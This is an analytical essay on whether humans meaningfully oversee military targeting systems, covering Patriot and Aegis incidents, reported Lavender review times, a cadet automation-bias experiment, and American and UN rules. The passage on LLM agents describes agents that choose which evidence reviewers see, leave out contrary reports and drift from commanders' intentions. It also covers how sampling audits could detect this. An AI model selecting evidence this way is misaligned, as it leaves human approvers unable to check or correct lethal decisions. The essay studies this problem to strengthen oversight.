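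The US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. On 23 March it classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A person approved the launch, but nearly all of that person's information came from the system that had misclassified the aircraft.

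On 2 April 2003, Patriot radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The officer did not realise that the battery, which was in automatic mode, would then fire on its own. It fired and hit an American F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software. The board also compared about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties with nine ballistic missile engagements. At that ratio, even a classifier that mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile raises about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms are wrong.

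Crews can also go wrong by ignoring their equipment. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew, under great stress, believed it was a fighter descending towards them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes this as a crew rejecting a correct identification by Aegis. That slightly oversimplifies what happened, because the system had the right data but the crew still had to interpret it.

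### Fourteen minutes a target

Staff who approve ground targets usually have more time than a missile crew, though how much more depends partly on the number of staff. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers work 12 hours each. That gives them 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. If each reviewer spends three hours of the shift on meals, handovers and meetings, the time falls to 10.8 minutes. If two people have to review every target, each has half as long.

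Whether 14.4 minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer does in that time. The philosopher Peter Asaro, cited by DiNapoli, holds that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed person is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate. In practice, a reviewer would have to do something like the following (the times are invented).

| Check | Error it could catch | Time |
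|---|---|---|
| Look at the original images before seeing the software's label | Wrong identification | 3 min |
| Find the date of each piece of evidence and compare old and new images | A building or vehicle whose use has changed | 4 min |
| Compare the site with no-strike lists and public maps | A school or clinic | 2 min |
| Establish who is nearby now and weigh the harm against the military gain | Excessive harm to civilians | 6 min |
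| Read the best evidence against the target | One-sided selection of evidence | 5 min |

These checks take 20 minutes each, so the force would need 28 reviewers to check 1,000 targets a day, or would have to limit itself to 720. Alternatively, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the 800 simplest targets, which would leave 32 minutes for each of the other 200. That works only if somebody can tell which targets are simple. The compound next to the school in Minab was a fixed site from an old list, and probably looked simple.

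A reviewer also needs the power to refuse, and a commander who doesn't treat every refusal as a delay. The share of targets that reviewers reject doesn't show whether they have this power, because a low share can result from either excellent software or careless review. A better test would be to slip 20 known mistakes into the queue during an exercise. Approval is a meaningful check if reviewers catch 18 of them, but mostly a formality if they catch four.

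Accurate software makes this harder. If 1% of targets are wrong, each of the 20 reviewers, handling 50 targets a day, sees an average of one wrong target every two days. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies which found that people more often accept a machine's advice without enough checking, an error called automation bias, when the machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

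### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Much of the public argument about review time concerns two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender deals with people, and what it does is disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Gospel had produced 100 targets per day in an earlier war, compared with about 50 per year previously.

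Six unnamed intelligence officers told the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, in an investigation published in April 2024, that Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although staff knew that around 10% of Lavender's marks were wrong.

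The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the definitions in international law and Israeli orders.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the report of seconds-long reviews was "likely incorrect". They attribute the results instead to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This is a passing remark in a paper on another subject, and it doesn't settle the matter. The two accounts also conflict less than they appear to, because an order to examine each target independently doesn't show how long anyone took over it. Accounts from six officers can't establish the average review time either. The military's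 logs could, but it hasn't published them.

If Kahn and colleagues are right about the cause, people made most of the decision before the loop began. A commander who accepts marks that are right 90% of the time has accepted about 3,700 wrong names in a list of 37,000. A later check that the person is a man would catch very few of them. Twenty seconds is about a fortieth of the 14.4 minutes in the example, but spending even 14 minutes on that check would have done little good.

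### Cadets, the public and bad advice

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues gives some of the best evidence on how people with military training treat a machine's advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

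Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wingtips and the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds per aircraft and parts of it were hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and was randomly right or wrong. Combining these options gave eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

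The main results cover the five easier rounds, in which a participant could see enough to check the advice.

| Result with an algorithm's advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

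The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the algorithm, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The public hardly responded to either the testing or the kind of adviser. An armed force would want its members to pay more attention to testing than to the kind of adviser.

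Part of the gap may come from skill. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. They suggest that the cadets' training helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

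Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow good advice from a machine, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful. About half of the advice was correct, so 44% of all rounds means that cadets kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. In most of those rounds, their first answer was probably right and the algorithm had agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet rounds are close to the roughly 524 expected if they had included every easy round with an algorithm's advice. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because switching to a wrong answer is a mistake either way.

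The experiment can't show how an officer would behave after reviewing 40 targets on the fifth night of a campaign. A wrong answer in the experiment wouldn't kill anyone. Participants could also see the aircraft themselves, while a reviewer who receives a finished case for a target often can't see the data the software used.

### When software chooses the evidence

Davidovic argues from this last difference that when LLM-based agents combine the intelligence on a target, the abilities that make them useful also leave a person's later approval without substance.

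An agent reinterprets the commander's aim, draws on a changing memory, and decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. By the time someone sees a proposed target, the agent has made most of the choices that determined it.

Her standard for human judgement is deliberately low. The judgement must at least be part of the explanation for why this target was hit and not another. She compares an approving officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police officer's omission explains the mistake.

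The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that human approval is always meaningless. Commanders have long relied on subordinates to select evidence, and courts deal with bad police files by requiring disclosure and letting defence lawyers look for gaps. So the argument depends on whether a reviewer can find out what the agent left out.

Suppose an agent reads 400 reports about a truck and shows the reviewer six. Software could add 20 of the other 394 at random. If 20 of the 394 contradict the agent's conclusion, the reviewer has a 66% chance of seeing at least one. If only one contradicts it, such as an analyst's note that a building is a school, the chance is 5%. Sampling can therefore expose an agent that routinely leaves out contrary reports, but it will usually miss a single vital one.

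Davidovic answers two other objections. The first is that people can supervise the agents as they work. She replies that agents do too much, too fast, for a person to follow, so another agent would have to supervise them, and people would then be judging how well the agents perform instead of judging targets. Her reply is convincing for live supervision but too strong as a general claim. An ordinary program can block every strike on a listed hospital without interpreting anything, and she recommends fixed elements of that kind herself. People can also audit a sample of cases afterwards if the agent keeps records they can understand.

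The other objection is that people exercise judgement before deployment, when they design, test and authorise the system. Davidovic accepts that people don't have to decide at every step. But she argues that an agent which rewrites its goals and keeps a memory of past missions can move so far from what its developers and commander intended that their intentions no longer explain its actions.

A crew that sets the Aegis missile-defence system to fire at fast objects heading for the ship has made a real decision in advance, because the rule is narrow and the crew can predict what it will do. Advance judgement is weaker for an agent told to "maintain air superiority", which may do things that nobody listed. Testing also helps less with such an agent. If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. That estimate holds only for situations like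 those in the tests and only while the system stays the same, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose memory keeps changing.

Someone also needs to be accountable for judgements made in advance. DiNapoli cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Civilian investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for the steering system faced any known consequences.

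Davidovic's case is therefore strong where an agent selects the evidence and the reviewer can't check that selection. It is much weaker for a detector that marks a vehicle in an image the reviewer can see, and she agrees that human judgement can make such systems safer. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Davidovic thinks it unrealistic to ban the agents she criticises. She wants armed forces to test them in new ways, limit how far removed a person's judgement may be from the outcome, and stop relying on a final signature as their main safeguard.

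### What the American rules cover

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials deliberately left "appropriate" vague because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

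The 2023 version of the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It requires realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by three senior officials before formal development and by three again before fielding. The earlier version did not include a ban or require a human in the loop either, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, incorrectly write that the directive mandates human involvement in every operational use of AI-based systems.

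Several kinds of weapon are exempt from that senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks are also exempt, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. Aegis and Patriot fit this description when they defend against missiles.

Under the directive's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but the directive doesn't specify when that selection expires. Just Security raises the case of a drone swarm that arrives 20 minutes later, when the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, a tank could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of 314 square kilometres that may also contain tanks from other units or vehicles that only look like tanks.

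The larger gap is software that only recommends. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it doesn't directly govern a program that writes a target list for a person to approve, however much influence the list has. Under the directive, software that proposes 1,000 targets a day doesn't need the senior approval required for a guided missile that picks its own target. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind the people who use such software. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played a part in drone strikes.

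On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties when they use it. It doesn't require the directive to cover software that recommends targets. On 16 September, after the deadline, Oliverio still cited the 2023 version as the Pentagon's rule.

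The same order cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That guidance included a ban on using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The cancellation appears to cover the published text of the ban, but the ban may survive in other policies or in the classified annex that the White House ordered.

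Oliverio reported on a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that can take evidence but can't pass laws. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a compressed kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement.

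Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the degree of autonomy was the wrong focus. He would ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails where a force will use it, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. These questions apply to systems that make recommendations as much as to weapons, so they would cover the software that the directive omits.

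### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

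The experts already have a draft. The December 2025 version, quoted by Davidovic, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use of such weapons complies with international law. The May 2025 version, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, called for states to detect and correct automation bias as far as possible. "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" does in the American directive, which may be why so many governments can accept it.

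The talks work by consensus, so any one government can block the result. They cover weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A target list that software writes and a person approves would probably fall outside any new rules too, even if the person spends only 20 seconds on each name.
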